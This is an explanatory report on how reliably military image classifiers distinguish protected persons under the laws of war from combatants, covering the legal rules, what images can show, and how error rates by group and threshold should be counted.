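# How reliably image classifiers recognise people protected by the laws of war when conditions change

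## The classification task and the people the law protects

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture, or part of a picture, to one of a fixed list of categories. Armed forces use classifiers to get through drone, satellite and ground-camera footage faster than human staff can. Some categories describe people, such as "person", "armed person", "combatant" and "civilian". The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, forbids direct attacks on many of the people in this footage: civilians who take no direct part in the fighting, soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly hurt to fight, and medical and religious personnel. This report calls all of them "protected persons". (The Fourth Geneva Convention uses the term more narrowly, for roughly people in the hands of a foreign power.) If a classifier labels a protected person as a combatant, that label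 can become part of the case for an attack.

### One image, from camera to decision

Suppose a small drone hovers over a village road at dusk and films a man walking with something long over his shoulder that could be a rifle or a hoe.

The sensor turns light into a grid of pixels, and from a few hundred metres away the man may fill only a few dozen of them. A thermal camera records heat instead of visible light, so it does not capture colour, including the red of a red cross. A detector then searches the grid for regions that resemble people and draws a box round each one. If it draws no box round the man, he is left out of every later step.

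Next, a classifier takes the pixels inside the box and computes a score for each class, or category, that its designers chose in advance. For example, it might give the man on the road 0.62 for combatant, 0.30 for civilian and 0.08 for medic. Engineers usually call the highest score the confidence score. A score of 0.62 doesn't necessarily mean that 62 out of 100 such men would be combatants, although it looks like a probability. The threshold is the score a label must reach before the system uses it. The system would label this man a combatant if the threshold were 0.6 but give him no label if it were 0.7, so the designers must decide beforehand what happens to people without a label.

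Many systems combine detection and classification, but missing a person and mislabelling a person are different errors. The list of classes also limits what any score can mean. A classifier with only the classes "combatant" and "civilian" has no class for a soldier raising his hands in surrender, so it will score him as one of those two.

The scores come from training. Engineers collect images, called the training data, and people label each one, for example as a civilian or a soldier. A training procedure runs the images through the program repeatedly and adjusts its internal numbers, often millions of them, until the output matches most of the human labels. The program relies on whatever patterns separate the labelled groups, since nobody writes down a rule for what a civilian looks like. If the soldiers in the training images mostly stood in snow, the program may use snow as a sign that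 an image shows a soldier.

Engineers test a trained classifier by running it on test data, which are labelled images kept out of training. A good score is evidence that the classifier works on people and places like those in the test images, but weaker evidence that it works on others. Engineers call the difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it is used on "distribution shift".

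How the label is used depends on the kind of system. In a decision-support system, an analyst sees it as a coloured box on a screen or an entry on a list of possible targets, and the analyst or a commander decides what to do. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human input. The essay *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* sets out this prevailing definition, and the US Department of Defense, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Human Rights Watch all use some version of it. Autonomous weapons are only one of AI's military uses, as Yordanova points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Armed Conflicts*, though press coverage tends to treat them and military AI as the same thing.

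The definition also covers the guns that navies have used for decades to shoot down incoming missiles, and missiles that home in on radar signals. These weapons pick out objects by a radio signature, or by speed and heading, so their long service is poor evidence of how well a machine can classify people.

The same classifier could be used in either kind of system. An analyst who sees a wrong label can overrule it, at least in principle, but nothing prompts them to look at someone the detector missed.

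### Distinction, civilians and the doubt rule

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and applies to international armed conflicts, mainly wars between states. Article 48 sets out its basic rule, known as distinction. The parties to a conflict must always tell civilians apart from combatants, and civilian property apart from military objectives, and they may aim their operations only at military objectives.

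Article 43 defines combatants as the members of a party's armed forces, apart from medical personnel and chaplains. Article 50 defines a civilian, broadly, as anyone who does not belong to the armed forces and has not joined a levée en masse, a spontaneous rising of inhabitants against an invader. Under the same article's doubt rule, anyone whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". The treaty does not quantify doubt, so engineers have to choose a classifier's threshold, such as 0.6 or 0.9, which the text neither approves nor forbids.

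Under Article 51, civilians "shall not be the object of attack", and they keep this protection "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The article also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those using a method or means that cannot be directed at a specific military objective.

Civil wars need a different dividing line, because a rebel group has no armed forces in the ordinary sense. The ICRC's *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009) bases it on "continuous combat function". People whose continuous function in an organised armed group is to take a direct part in hostilities cease to be civilians for as long as they hold that function. Everyone else outside the state's forces and such groups is a civilian. A person's function is a role held over weeks or months, and a single image can show little of it.

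### When a civilian loses protection

Neither the Geneva Conventions nor their Protocols define direct participation in hostilities. Between 2003 and 2008 the ICRC, the Geneva organisation that promotes this body of law, held five meetings with 40 to 50 legal experts each to work out a definition. The experts did not all agree, and the guidance that followed expresses the ICRC's own position. Only states can make binding law, by treaty or by custom. The ICRC test applies to a specific act, which must meet all three of these conditions:

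1. Threshold of harm: the act is likely to harm the military operations or capacity of a party to the conflict, or else to kill, injure or destroy persons or objects protected against direct attack.
2. Direct causation: there is a direct causal link between the act and that harm, or between the harm and a coordinated military operation of which the act is an integral part.
3. Belligerent nexus: the act is specifically designed to cause the harm in support of one party and to the detriment of another.

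Diakonia's *The principle of distinction*, an explainer from a Swedish aid organisation, discusses two difficult cases, the driver of a truck carrying weapons and a cook who prepares food for an armed force. A civilian cook does not meet the second condition, since a meal harms the enemy only through a long chain of other people's acts. The driver's case is harder. Bringing shells to a gun that is firing seems to be an integral part of an operation, while moving the same shells between warehouses far from the front probably is not, even though the truck may look identical on both trips.

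Protection also depends on timing. Under the ICRC's reading, direct participation includes preparing for the specific act, travelling to the place where it is carried out and coming back. The person then regains protection but may still face prosecution. On this view, a farmer who fights on some nights but has no continuous role in an armed group is a lawful target during those episodes and a protected civilian when working in the fields the next morning.

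The ICRC's guidance also presumes protection in more cases than the treaty does. Article 50 presumes that a person is a civilian when their status is in doubt. The guidance recommends extending the presumption of protection to doubt about whether a known civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities. This second kind of doubt is the relevant one for a classifier that flags "hostile behaviour", and the guidance covers it most plainly but is not binding.

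### People out of the fight, medics and chaplains

Some combatants are protected too. Article 41 forbids attacking anyone who is hors de combat, French for "out of the fight". This covers people who are in the power of an adverse party, who clearly express an intention to surrender, or who are unconscious or otherwise incapacitated by wounds or sickness and so cannot defend themselves. They are protected only if they abstain from hostile acts and do not try to escape. Article 42 also protects people parachuting from an aircraft in distress during their descent, but not airborne troops. Combatants are therefore not always lawful targets, and a classifier can correctly identify an enemy uniform on someone it is unlawful to attack.

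The prohibition covers anyone who "is recognized" or "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as hors de combat, so failing to notice this does not automatically excuse an attack. How much "should" requires is debatable. *Bombs, Bots* argues that it depends on the information reasonably available to the attacker, so a soldier clearing a trench, who can hear screams and look at each person, has to recognise more of the wounded than a pilot does. That argument is about when people have broken the law. How many wounded people a camera system mislabels from the air has to be measured separately.

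Article 24 of the First Geneva Convention protects military medical personnel who work exclusively in that role, and chaplains attached to the armed forces. Article 15 of the later Additional Protocol I extends protection to civilian medical and religious personnel. Articles 38 to 44 of the Convention govern the red cross, red crescent and now disused red lion and sun emblems. Additional Protocol III added the red crystal in 2005.

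Medical personnel are protected whether or not they wear the emblem, which only makes their protection visible. Under Article 18, parties must "endeavour" to make medical and religious personnel identifiable, and civilian medics in areas of fighting "should" be recognisable by the emblem and an identity card. Under Article 13, as printed in the ICRC's *Additional Protocol I of 1977* (1977), the staff of a civilian medical unit may also carry light individual weapons to defend themselves or their patients without this counting as a harmful act. Armed sentries may guard the unit as well. A system that treats every visible weapon as the mark of a combatant will therefore misclassify armed medical staff.

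### Precautions, and whom the rules bind

Article 57 sets out what attackers must do before and during an attack. Its duties fall on the people "who plan or decide upon an attack", whatever software they use. They must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is neither civilian nor under special protection. They must choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise incidental civilian harm, and refrain from an attack if they expect that harm to be excessive in relation to the military advantage. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, they must cancel or suspend the attack. Article 36 separately obliges states to examine the legality of new weapons, a duty called legal review.

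The four Geneva Conventions bind 196 states, in practice all of them. Additional Protocol I had 174 parties in June 2024 (ICRC, 2024), and Andorra joined in 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and India, Israel and Turkey have not signed it. Their absence matters for this subject because several of these six states are major makers of armed drones.

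Customary law, which arises from what states do out of a sense of legal obligation, fills most of this gap. Diakonia describes distinction as a customary rule that binds every state. *Study on customary international humanitarian law*, Henckaerts's 2005 summary of a large ICRC study, has the fullest list of customary rules. According to that list, every customary rule in the table below applies in civil wars as well as in wars between states.

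| Rule | Treaty article | Customary rule |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguish civilians from combatants | Protocol I, Art. 48 | 1 |
| Civilians keep protection unless and while they participate directly | Protocol I, Art. 51 | 6 |
| In doubt, treat the person as a civilian | Protocol I, Art. 50 | None listed |
| No attack on people hors de combat | Protocol I, Art. 41 | 47 |
| Verify targets; cancel if the target proves not to be military | Protocol I, Art. 57 | 16, 19 |
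| Respect and protect medical and religious personnel | First Convention, Art. 24; Protocol I, Art. 15 | 25, 27 |
| No attack on personnel who display the emblem lawfully | First Convention, Arts. 24 and 38–44 | 30 |

Unlike the other rules, the doubt rule has no customary counterpart in the Henckaerts list as worded, so it has less force for states outside the Protocol, although the duty to verify still binds them. Rule 47 is also slightly narrower than the treaty, because it covers people "who are recognized as hors de combat" but omits the treaty's phrase about those who should be recognized as such.

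### The open question

Opponents of autonomous weapons, quoted in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, predict "great, if not insurmountable, difficulties" in telling lawful targets from unlawful ones. The essay responds that machines can already match clothing to an enemy uniform and can reliably recognise the usual gestures of surrender. To choose between these positions, readers need to know how often image classifiers miss protected persons or put them in the wrong class, and under what conditions. Few researchers have published error counts for protected persons, and most published results concern people in general, or only vehicles and other objects.

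## Protected status and what an image can show

Counting a classifier's errors requires knowing the correct label for every person in the test images. Anyone can check whether a picture shows a cat by looking at it, but whether someone is a civilian or hors de combat depends on facts that are not themselves visible, such as whether they belong to an army or what they did ten minutes earlier. A classifier can learn only visible signs of legal status, such as a uniform for army membership or raised hands for surrender. Its labels are legally correct only to the extent that these signs match people's actual status where the images are taken.

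Sari (2026) writes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that autonomous weapons generally work by comparing sensor data with a target profile their operators defined beforehand. Sari divides the legal duty to verify a target into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, characterising the person or object legally, and singling out the individual concerned. A match with the profile can help single someone out, but it can replace the legal characterisation only if everyone who fits the profile is a lawful target.

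An image often does not show whether a person is protected, so a system may rely on indirect signs. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, describe a hypothetical system whose designers treat prepaid phone cards as a sign of the enemy, although migrant workers in the area also use them heavily. Another hypothetical system flags groups of armed men, some of whom are hunting or celebrating. Both researchers work at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, whose *Bias in Military AI* (2024) mentions a cruder sign, the assumption that men of a certain age in a certain place are lawful targets. These examples are illustrations, not counted errors. Bruun and Bo expect the problem to be worst where fighters wear no uniform, because a system's profile of the enemy then has to rest on assumptions about how enemies behave.

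The evidence of protected status also varies with the grounds for protection. It may be a mark, such as an emblem or the absence of a uniform, or an expression of surrender. For the wounded, it is their physical condition, and for civilians who may have joined the fighting, it is their conduct over time.

### Marks and objects

Emblems and uniforms can be hard to identify in an image, even though they are designed to be recognised by eye. *A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024) includes a photograph of two British armoured vehicles, one belonging to engineers and the other to medics, that look almost identical apart from some small emblems on the medics' vehicle. Low resolution, bad weather or a partly blocked view can hide an emblem even from a camera that records colour. A medic's armband is much smaller than a vehicle's emblem, and if a classifier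 misses it, the only evidence left is an army uniform.

The absence of a uniform is weaker evidence of a person's status. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* points out that in some civil wars fighters and civilians look alike and carry the same arms, and some fighters wear civilian clothes because they have no uniforms.

If the long object over the shoulder of the man on the village road is a hoe, the case raises no difficult legal question. The classifier has mistaken one object for another, and a sharper image might have prevented the error. Such mistakes put people in some jobs at more risk than others. *Bombs, Bots* describes a hypothetical drone that mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols, and therefore tends to attack janitors and secretaries.

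If the man is carrying a real rifle to guard goats from thieves, the classifier identifies the rifle correctly but gets his status wrong, and a better image will not correct the error. Firing the rifle does not necessarily change his status either. Under the ICRC guidance, civilians who use necessary and proportionate force against looting or murder by marauding soldiers are not taking a direct part in hostilities, because they are not acting to support one side against the other.

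### Wounds

A wounded soldier who keeps firing remains a lawful target. A classifier that has learned to associate blood or a slumped posture with protection would wrongly label this soldier as protected, although that error would not expose a protected person to attack.

The opposite error is more worrying. A soldier lying still in a field may be unconscious, dead, asleep or waiting in ambush. In *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023) reproduce eight drone images from YouTube videos. They describe three as showing soldiers in hiding and the others as showing wounded or dead people or a medical team with a stretcher, and they recognise that a system has to separate these groups. Posture alone may not be enough to do this, and it cannot reveal whether a soldier is unconscious or asleep, which can matter legally. Umbrello and Wood note in *Autonomous Weapons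 Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status* that a combatant knocked unconscious in the fighting is protected but one asleep in barracks is not.

### Conduct over time

A man stands at a street corner with a telephone. If he is one of several lookouts in an ambush, the ICRC considers him a direct participant, even if the ambush would have succeeded without him. If he is a shopkeeper calling his sister, he is a protected civilian. His status depends on what he says and whether an attack relies on it. *Bombs, Bots* accepts that lookouts and people who direct mortar fire by phone can be hard to detect, and suggests that a cautious program would treat them as civilians until it had conclusive evidence.

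The third condition of the ICRC test, belligerent nexus, concerns the objective purpose of an act, so an attacker does not usually have to determine a person's state of mind. The attacker must infer the purpose from facts that others could verify, but an image may not show those facts. In the ICRC's example, a driver who does not know that the vehicle contains a remote-controlled bomb keeps protection from direct attack, and the vehicle looks the same whether or not the driver knows.

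A longer recording would help with some of these cases, for instance by showing whether the man at the corner phones someone each time a patrol passes. It would not justify treating him as a permanent target, because the guidance limits direct participation to specific acts. The ICRC supports this limit partly because it thinks attackers cannot reliably establish that a civilian who is doing nothing hostile now has fought repeatedly in the past and intends to do so again.

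### A camera mistaken for a weapon

People looking at images make these mistakes too. On 12 July 2007, US Army Apache helicopters fired on a group of men in the New Baghdad district of Baghdad. Among the dead were two Reuters employees, the photographer Namir Noor-Eldeen and his assistant Saeed Chmagh. The Americans, who were not using an image classifier, probably mistook Noor-Eldeen's camera and long lens for a rocket-propelled grenade launcher.

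The US Army's *Investigation into Civilian Casualties Resulting from an Engagement on 12 July 2007* (2010) reproduces stills from the gun-camera film. Within about a minute of the first still, a cameraman peers round the corner of a wall and points a lens at an American Humvee. Soldiers from the ground company that searched the site photographed a Canon camera, an AK-47 and an RPG-7 grenade launcher, and another team recovered pictures of a Humvee from Canon memory cards. The captions on the stills identify men standing close to the cameramen as armed insurgents. These surroundings made it more plausible to mistake the camera for a weapon, and people a few steps apart could have had different legal status.

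The Christian Science Monitor reported in April 2010 that the internal investigation found the helicopter crews had complied with the laws of war and their rules of engagement. That finding concerns the crews' conduct, but mistaking a photographer for a fighter is a recognition error whether or not the attack was lawful.

Another still shows men trying to load a wounded person into a black van. The caption reads "3 Military Aged Males, including Driver", which gives their sex and approximate age but not whether they had protected status. Later stills show soldiers carrying a wounded girl and a wounded boy from the van. The investigating officer recommended that the military encourage or require journalists to wear identifying vests. Vests would add a visible marker where conduct is easy to misread, but they would also leave journalists responsible for making themselves recognisable.

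### How people produce the labels

Annotators, who label the training images, seldom see army records or medical reports, so they judge status from the same visual proxies that the classifier will learn. Two annotators may disagree because the image is unclear, because their instructions do not cover armed medics, or because only one knows that farmers in the region carry rifles.

Better images and instructions reduce disagreement but do not always remove doubt. The US Army investigators in Baghdad could stop the film at any frame and knew that two journalists had died. In their captions, they still wrote "possible cameras" in one place and "probable telephoto lens" in others. An annotator who can choose only "civilian" or "combatant" cannot record that doubt.

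Agreement between annotators can also be misleading. Suppose 100 people in a set of test images carry rifles, and 20 of them are herders. If the annotators label everyone with a rifle a "combatant", they will agree on all 100. A classifier that repeats their labels will get a perfect score on these people while mislabelling 20 protected persons. More testing against the same labels can't expose the mistake, because the labels lack validity, meaning that they don't match the legal status they are supposed to record.

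Hinck and colleagues propose to collect footage from social media, video platforms and military archives, annotate it, and train a classifier to separate protected from unprotected people. They want an even spread of situations, by day and by night. An annotator would still need evidence from outside the image, such as a medical record or a witness, to know whether a motionless soldier in a clip was unconscious or hiding. In a staged scene the organisers know each actor's role, but actors may not move as frightened or injured people do.

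Bruun and Bo recommend diverse teams for collecting and labelling data, which should help with local customs that outsiders misread. They also point out that representing a particular population well in the data requires more information about it, and gathering that information can mean more surveillance and less privacy.

### Which class should the system recognise?

A system can look for protected people and treat everyone else as a possible target, or it can look for combatants and treat everyone else as protected. In at least one passage of their 2023 paper, Hinck and colleagues favour looking for combatants. They reason that protection covers every situation except active participation in fighting, so the practical task is to recognise combatants. Their proposal for radio tags follows the same logic. Every portable weapon would carry a tag, and an attacking system would spare people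 without one. They acknowledge that this would require every manufacturer to take part and every existing weapon to be refitted. Elsewhere they suggest analysing posture to recognise people who are wounded or surrendering, so they do not keep to one design throughout.

The choice matters most when a system encounters someone unlike the people in its training data. Suppose a woman in a wheelchair comes into view, and the training data contained no wheelchairs. A system that looks for emblems, raised hands and wounds finds none of them and leaves her among the possible targets. A system that requires positive evidence of a combatant finds none either, so it treats her as protected. The second system will also spare some unfamiliar fighters, which shifts more of the harm from errors onto the attacking side. This second approach fits the doubt rule much better, because that rule doesn't require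 civilians to prove their status.

The label "everyone else" is not a complete safeguard, however. A classifier with only two classes may mistake a crutch for a rifle and label its owner a combatant. People whom the detector misses receive no label at all, and Bruun and Bo give the example of wheelchair users, whom a system might overlook when estimating how many civilians are near a target. Searching for combatants also does not protect soldiers who have surrendered or collapsed. They may still wear a uniform, and a system that relies on radio tags could count a wounded soldier lying beside a tagged rifle as armed. Such a system would still need some way to recognise people who are out of the fight.

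A stricter version would attack only people who are firing. John Canning, an early contributor to the American debate, advocated limits of this sort, and Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, agrees that a unit still firing has clearly not surrendered. But Sparrow objects on military grounds that troops would learn to hold their fire whenever such a weapon came within range, as they would be entitled to do. *Bombs, Bots* considers it unlikely that targeting people whom a system positively identifies as armed and using their weapons in a hostile way will hit protected persons. A herder who shoots at marauding soldiers is an exception, and how much this exception matters depends on how many civilians in a given war have to defend themselves.

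### Does recognising surrender mean reading intentions?

Sparrow argues that surrender is harder to recognise than an enemy soldier or a tank. The argument runs as follows:

1. It is wrong to attack people who have surrendered, so a weapon that selects its own targets may need to recognise surrender.
2. The actions that signal surrender vary between countries and types of military unit, and the two sides may understand them differently.
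3. Recognising surrender is therefore a matter of recognising intentions. People who surrender intend to stop fighting and place themselves under enemy control. They intend the enemy to notice this, and they intend to make it unreasonable for the enemy not to notice.
4. Some people feign surrender to gain an advantage, which the law calls perfidy, and attacking them can be legitimate. The weapon must therefore tell real intentions from feigned ones.
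5. Humans have a highly developed ability to interpret one another's intentions, and a machine would find it extremely hard to match.

The extra intention in the third premise comes from the idea that surrender is "performative". Like a promise, it takes effect when someone expresses it under the right conditions, and it turns a lawful target into a protected person. Sparrow concludes that surrender will be extremely difficult for robots to recognise in many contexts. He does not call it impossible in principle, and in 2015 he forecast that the difficulty would last for perhaps several decades.

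*Bombs, Bots* argues that the third premise misreads the law. Article 41 protects a person who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, so the enemy does not have to detect an intention that the person has not made clear. Soldiers can express this intention by laying down their arms and raising their hands, showing a white flag or speaking. Aircraft can waggle their wings, and ships can lower their flags. A genuine gesture also involves giving up the means to fight, and somebody who waves a white flag while shooting gains no protection from it.

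This is a good legal answer, though Sparrow was writing about ethics and expressly left legality to others. It also makes feigned surrender less important for measuring protection. A system that treats every signal it recognises as genuine will spare some people who are pretending, which may be a serious military disadvantage, but it will not attack someone whose genuine signal it has recognised.

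The second premise is easier to defend. A surrendering soldier with an injured arm may raise only one hand, and another may have no white cloth. A person nearby might understand either one immediately, while a classifier trained on textbook poses might not. Experiments are needed to measure how often classifiers fail in this way. On the separate question of what failure rate would be acceptable, Sparrow offers three possible standards without choosing between them: the actual performance of human soldiers, the performance of soldiers who take every reasonable care, and near-perfection.

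Protected status is also hard to recognise because it can depend on context, as Umbrello and Wood illustrate with an imaginary encounter from the 1991 Gulf War. A coalition tank brigade, far from any other friendly troops, meets an Iraqi platoon that has only small arms and no visible means of calling for help. The Iraqis are healthy and have not surrendered, but they cannot harm the tanks. Umbrello and Wood argue that they can therefore count as hors de combat, so long as they do not act with hostility or try to escape. If coalition foot soldiers accompany the tanks, the Iraqis lose that status because they can harm the soldiers.

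This is a broad reading of Article 41. Umbrello and Wood accept that people can reasonably disagree about the tank case, and admit they have no direct answer to the objection that armies may lawfully attack a distant supply train whose crew cannot fight back. They are more persuasive on the narrower point that knowing whether someone is armed, wounded or conscious is rarely enough to decide whether that person is protected without also knowing what both sides can do. An annotator who saw only the Iraqi platoon would have to give it the same label in both encounters, and on their reading one of those labels would be wrong.

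## Counting errors separately for each class

If the organisers of a test know the true legal status of everyone in the images, as they would in a staged scene, they can compare each person's status with the classifier's label. How they add up the results matters, because a classifier can be right about nearly everyone and still label more protected persons than fighters as combatants.

### The error table

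Engineers usually begin with a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true class and a column for each label the system assigns. If the system has to detect people before labelling them, the table also needs a column for people it missed. In the example below, 2,000 people pass in front of a camera, 100 of them combatants and 1,900 protected persons. The detector finds all of them.

| True status | Labelled combatant | Labelled protected | Not detected | Total |
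|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combatant | 90 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| Protected person | 95 | 1,805 | 0 | 1,900 |
| Total | 185 | 1,815 | 0 | 2,000 |

Four rates come from this table:

- Recall is the share of the true members of a class that the classifier labels correctly. For combatants it is 90 out of 100, or 90%.
- Precision is the share of the people with a given label who truly belong to that class. For the label "combatant" it is 90 out of 185, or 49%. For the label "protected" it is over 99%.
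- The false-combatant rate is the share of protected persons whom the classifier labels as combatants: 95 out of 1,900, or 5%.
- The missed-person rate is the share of people in view whom the system does not detect at all. Here it is zero.

The classifier labels 1,895 of the 2,000 people correctly, an accuracy of 94.75%. A program that labelled everyone as protected would score 95%. Accuracy gives the same weight to a mistake that exposes a civilian to attack as to one that spares a fighter, and it mostly reflects performance on the larger class. The precision of 49% is more informative, because it means that a person labelled "combatant" is slightly more likely to be protected than to be a combatant.

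Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of combatants among the people the system classifies. In a test set of 1,000 combatants and 1,000 protected persons, the same classifier would label 900 combatants and 50 protected persons as combatants, a precision of 95%. A test set with equal numbers can therefore make the label look much more trustworthy than it would be in a village with few combatants.

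Now suppose conditions in the field differ from those in the training data, so that recall for combatants falls to 70% and the false-combatant rate rises to 15%. The same 2,000 people give these results:

| Measure | Original conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Combatants labelled combatant | 90 | 70 |
| Protected persons labelled combatant | 95 | 285 |
| Precision of the label "combatant" | 49% | 20% |
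| Accuracy | 94.75% | 84.25% |

An accuracy of 84% may still sound respectable, but four out of five people with the label "combatant" are now protected persons.

The false-combatant rate can also mislead when reported without the missed-person rate. Under the original conditions, if the detector misses 300 of the 1,900 protected persons and the classifier still mislabels 5% of the 1,600 it receives, it labels 80 of them as combatants, or 4.2% of all 1,900. The false-combatant rate has improved, even though the system now overlooks 15% of the people in view.

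Some published recall figures leave out people the software failed to detect. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) describes a pilot of a camera system that detects children and estimates their ages. One of its recall figures covers only children whose faces the software found, and the paper reports that absolute recall is lower.

### Average precision and the threshold in use

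Papers on detectors seldom lead with error tables. Their usual headline score is average precision, which researchers calculate in several steps:

1. They sort the detector's boxes by confidence score.
2. They count a box as correct if it overlaps enough with a box that an annotator drew. The measure of overlap is the area the two boxes share, divided by the area they cover together, and a common minimum is 50%.
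3. They lower the confidence threshold bit by bit. This usually raises recall, because more boxes get through, and lowers precision, because more of them are wrong.
4. They average the precision over all values of recall from 0 to 1, as *Deep Learning Techniques for Visual Counting* (2022) explains. Many benchmarks then average again over all the classes and over stricter overlap rules, and call the result mean average precision.

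Average precision is a reasonable way to compare detectors before anyone has chosen a threshold. A system in use has a threshold, and only the errors made at that threshold affect the people it films. *One Metric to Measure them All* (2020) shows three sets of detections that have very different precision and recall curves but the same average precision. The score does not show how many people a detector missed or how many of its boxes were false.

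*Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) adds that average precision is insensitive to the confidence scores themselves and does not indicate which threshold to use. Average precision depends on the order of the scores, so it would stay the same if an engineer halved every score a detector produced. But no score could then exceed 0.5, and a system with a threshold of 0.6 would detect nobody.

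The choice of threshold can make a large difference to how many people a detector misses. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ran eight detectors on street images containing 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. With no minimum score, the detector ALFNet missed 7% of the pedestrians. It missed 34% at a threshold of 0.25, 44% at 0.5 and 61% at 0.75. Another detector, Cascade R-CNN, missed only 11% even at 0.75. The test did not involve the pedestrians' legal status.

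Choosing a threshold also means deciding which errors to accept. At one threshold the child-labour system had a recall of 83% and a precision of 64%, and at a stricter one it had a recall of 60% and a precision of 90%. The F1 score, a standard measure that combines the two, was 0.72 in both cases, so it could not be used to choose between them. The paper argues that the child-protection organisation should make this choice rather than the developers, because it depends on which errors are worse. The figures come from only 58 hand-labelled items.

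In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual metrics in research on cars prevent an evaluation suited to the application. They propose sorting detection errors into categories by fixed rules. For protected persons, the equivalent is to publish the full error table at the threshold the system will use.

### Worst-group error

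The false-combatant rate of 5% is itself an average. Suppose 20 of the 1,900 protected persons are wounded soldiers in uniform, and the classifier labels all 20 as combatants, along with 75 of the other 1,880 people. The false-combatant rate is then 100% for the wounded soldiers and 4% for the other protected persons, but still 5% overall.

Worst-group error can reveal such failures. Testers divide the number of errors in each group by the number of people in that group, then report the highest result. Research papers more often report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes it as a guide to performance when a classifier is used mostly on people from the hardest group.

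*ProME* (2026) points out that the proportions of the groups may change once a system is in use, even if the cases within each group stay the same. If the camera in the example moved to a field hospital, and 200 of the next 1,900 protected persons were wounded soldiers, the classifier would label about 268 protected persons as combatants. The overall false-combatant rate would rise from 5% to 14%, even though the classifier would recognise each group as reliably as before.

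Low worst-group accuracy is common in image and text classification. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) reports worst-group accuracy ranging from 35% to 82% for ordinary training on nine benchmarks, which include bird photographs, online comments and chest X-rays. None of the benchmarks measures how well classifiers recognise protected persons.

A good worst-group score applies only to the groups as the testers sampled them. On a benchmark of celebrity photographs, one training method did slightly better than the approach proposed in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation*, but its worst-group accuracy fell by about 34.7% when the researchers changed the make-up of the minority group. A classifier that recognises wounded soldiers on grass in a test might likewise fail to recognise them on rubble. Testers also cannot calculate an error rate for a group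 they did not think to label.

A group's average error rate can hide a higher rate in a smaller group within it. In their 2018 *Gender Shades* audit, Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial programs that classified people's gender from their faces. The programs were nearly always right about lighter-skinned men but wrong about darker-skinned women more than 30% of the time, according to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026). An average for all women, or for all darker-skinned people, would have made that failure look smaller. Testers therefore need to count errors separately for combinations of groups, and of groups with conditions such as light and viewing angle. They call each combination a slice, for example children seen from above at dusk.

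### Children in street images

Much of the published evidence on error rates by group comes from research on pedestrian detection for cars. That research covers people in general, but a detector that overlooks children on a street could also overlook them in a war.

In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared eight pedestrian detectors on four sets of street images. Two annotators marked each pedestrian as a child or an adult, and a third person helped settle disagreements. On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of the children and 23.8% of the adults. All eight missed a larger share of the children than of the adults, though their overall quality varied greatly. Faster R-CNN missed 26% of children and 5% of adults, while PRNet missed 61% of children and 45% of adults.

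Only 591 of the 20,115 people with age labels were children. Pooling everyone would have given an average miss rate of about 24.3%, barely above the adult figure. The study included only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them, so these were relatively easy cases. Detectors have since improved, so the absolute rates do not describe current systems, and the study is now mainly useful as a historical record of how large the gap could be.

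The same study shows why light has to be a separate condition. The detectors missed 63.2% of children and 37.7% of adults at night, compared with 41.3% and 18.8% by day. The results for women and men are even stronger evidence, because the gap between them appeared mainly at night. Over all the images, the detectors missed women only 1.2 percentage points more often than men, which was not statistically significant. The gap was 0.1 points by day and 3.4 points at night, when six of the eight detectors missed women significantly more often than men.

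A statistically insignificant difference does not establish equal treatment, however. In rain, three of the four detectors designed specifically for pedestrians no longer had a significant gap between children and adults, but the average gap was 21.6 points, slightly more than the 21.3 points in dry weather. Li and colleagues suggest that rain may reduce bias, although they call the improvement marginal. More probably, there were too few children in the rain for a firm result. Every detector's miss rate for children in rain is a multiple of 5%, as it would be if there were only 20 of them.

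Two more recent papers are about recognising that a person is a child. *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (2025) tested publicly available methods that need no further training. DeepSeek-V3, a language model given only the captions, identified 45.9% of the images with children. Amazon's image service failed when a child's face was hidden or only partly visible. Even the best method missed many children.

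The 2026 child-labour pilot had similar difficulty with the youngest children. A register listed four children aged six or under at the site, but the system filed only one or two records a day for them. The system found the children but had trouble estimating their ages. A carried infant's face was usually turned away or pressed against the adult, and when the system used the body instead, 89% of its estimates were its default age of 22.4 years.

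### Wheelchairs, canes, darkness and clothing

In *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) filmed volunteers using wheelchairs, walkers and canes in a Montreal car park, then trained seven detectors to tell nine categories apart. YOLOX had the best overall score, a mean average precision of 49.5%, but it scored 72.2% for people in self-propelled wheelchairs and 8.8% for people with canes. No detector scored above 14% for cane users.

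These scores reflect wrong categories as well as missed people, so they are not miss rates. The detectors often found cane users but confused them with pedestrians who had no mobility aid. That kind of error is serious if the person's label depends on a long thin object, as it did for the man with a hoe on the village road. For people partly hidden from the camera, YOLOX's mean average precision fell from 56% to 13%, while its average recall rose from 80% to 85%. The fall in average precision therefore does not mean that YOLOX missed most of them.

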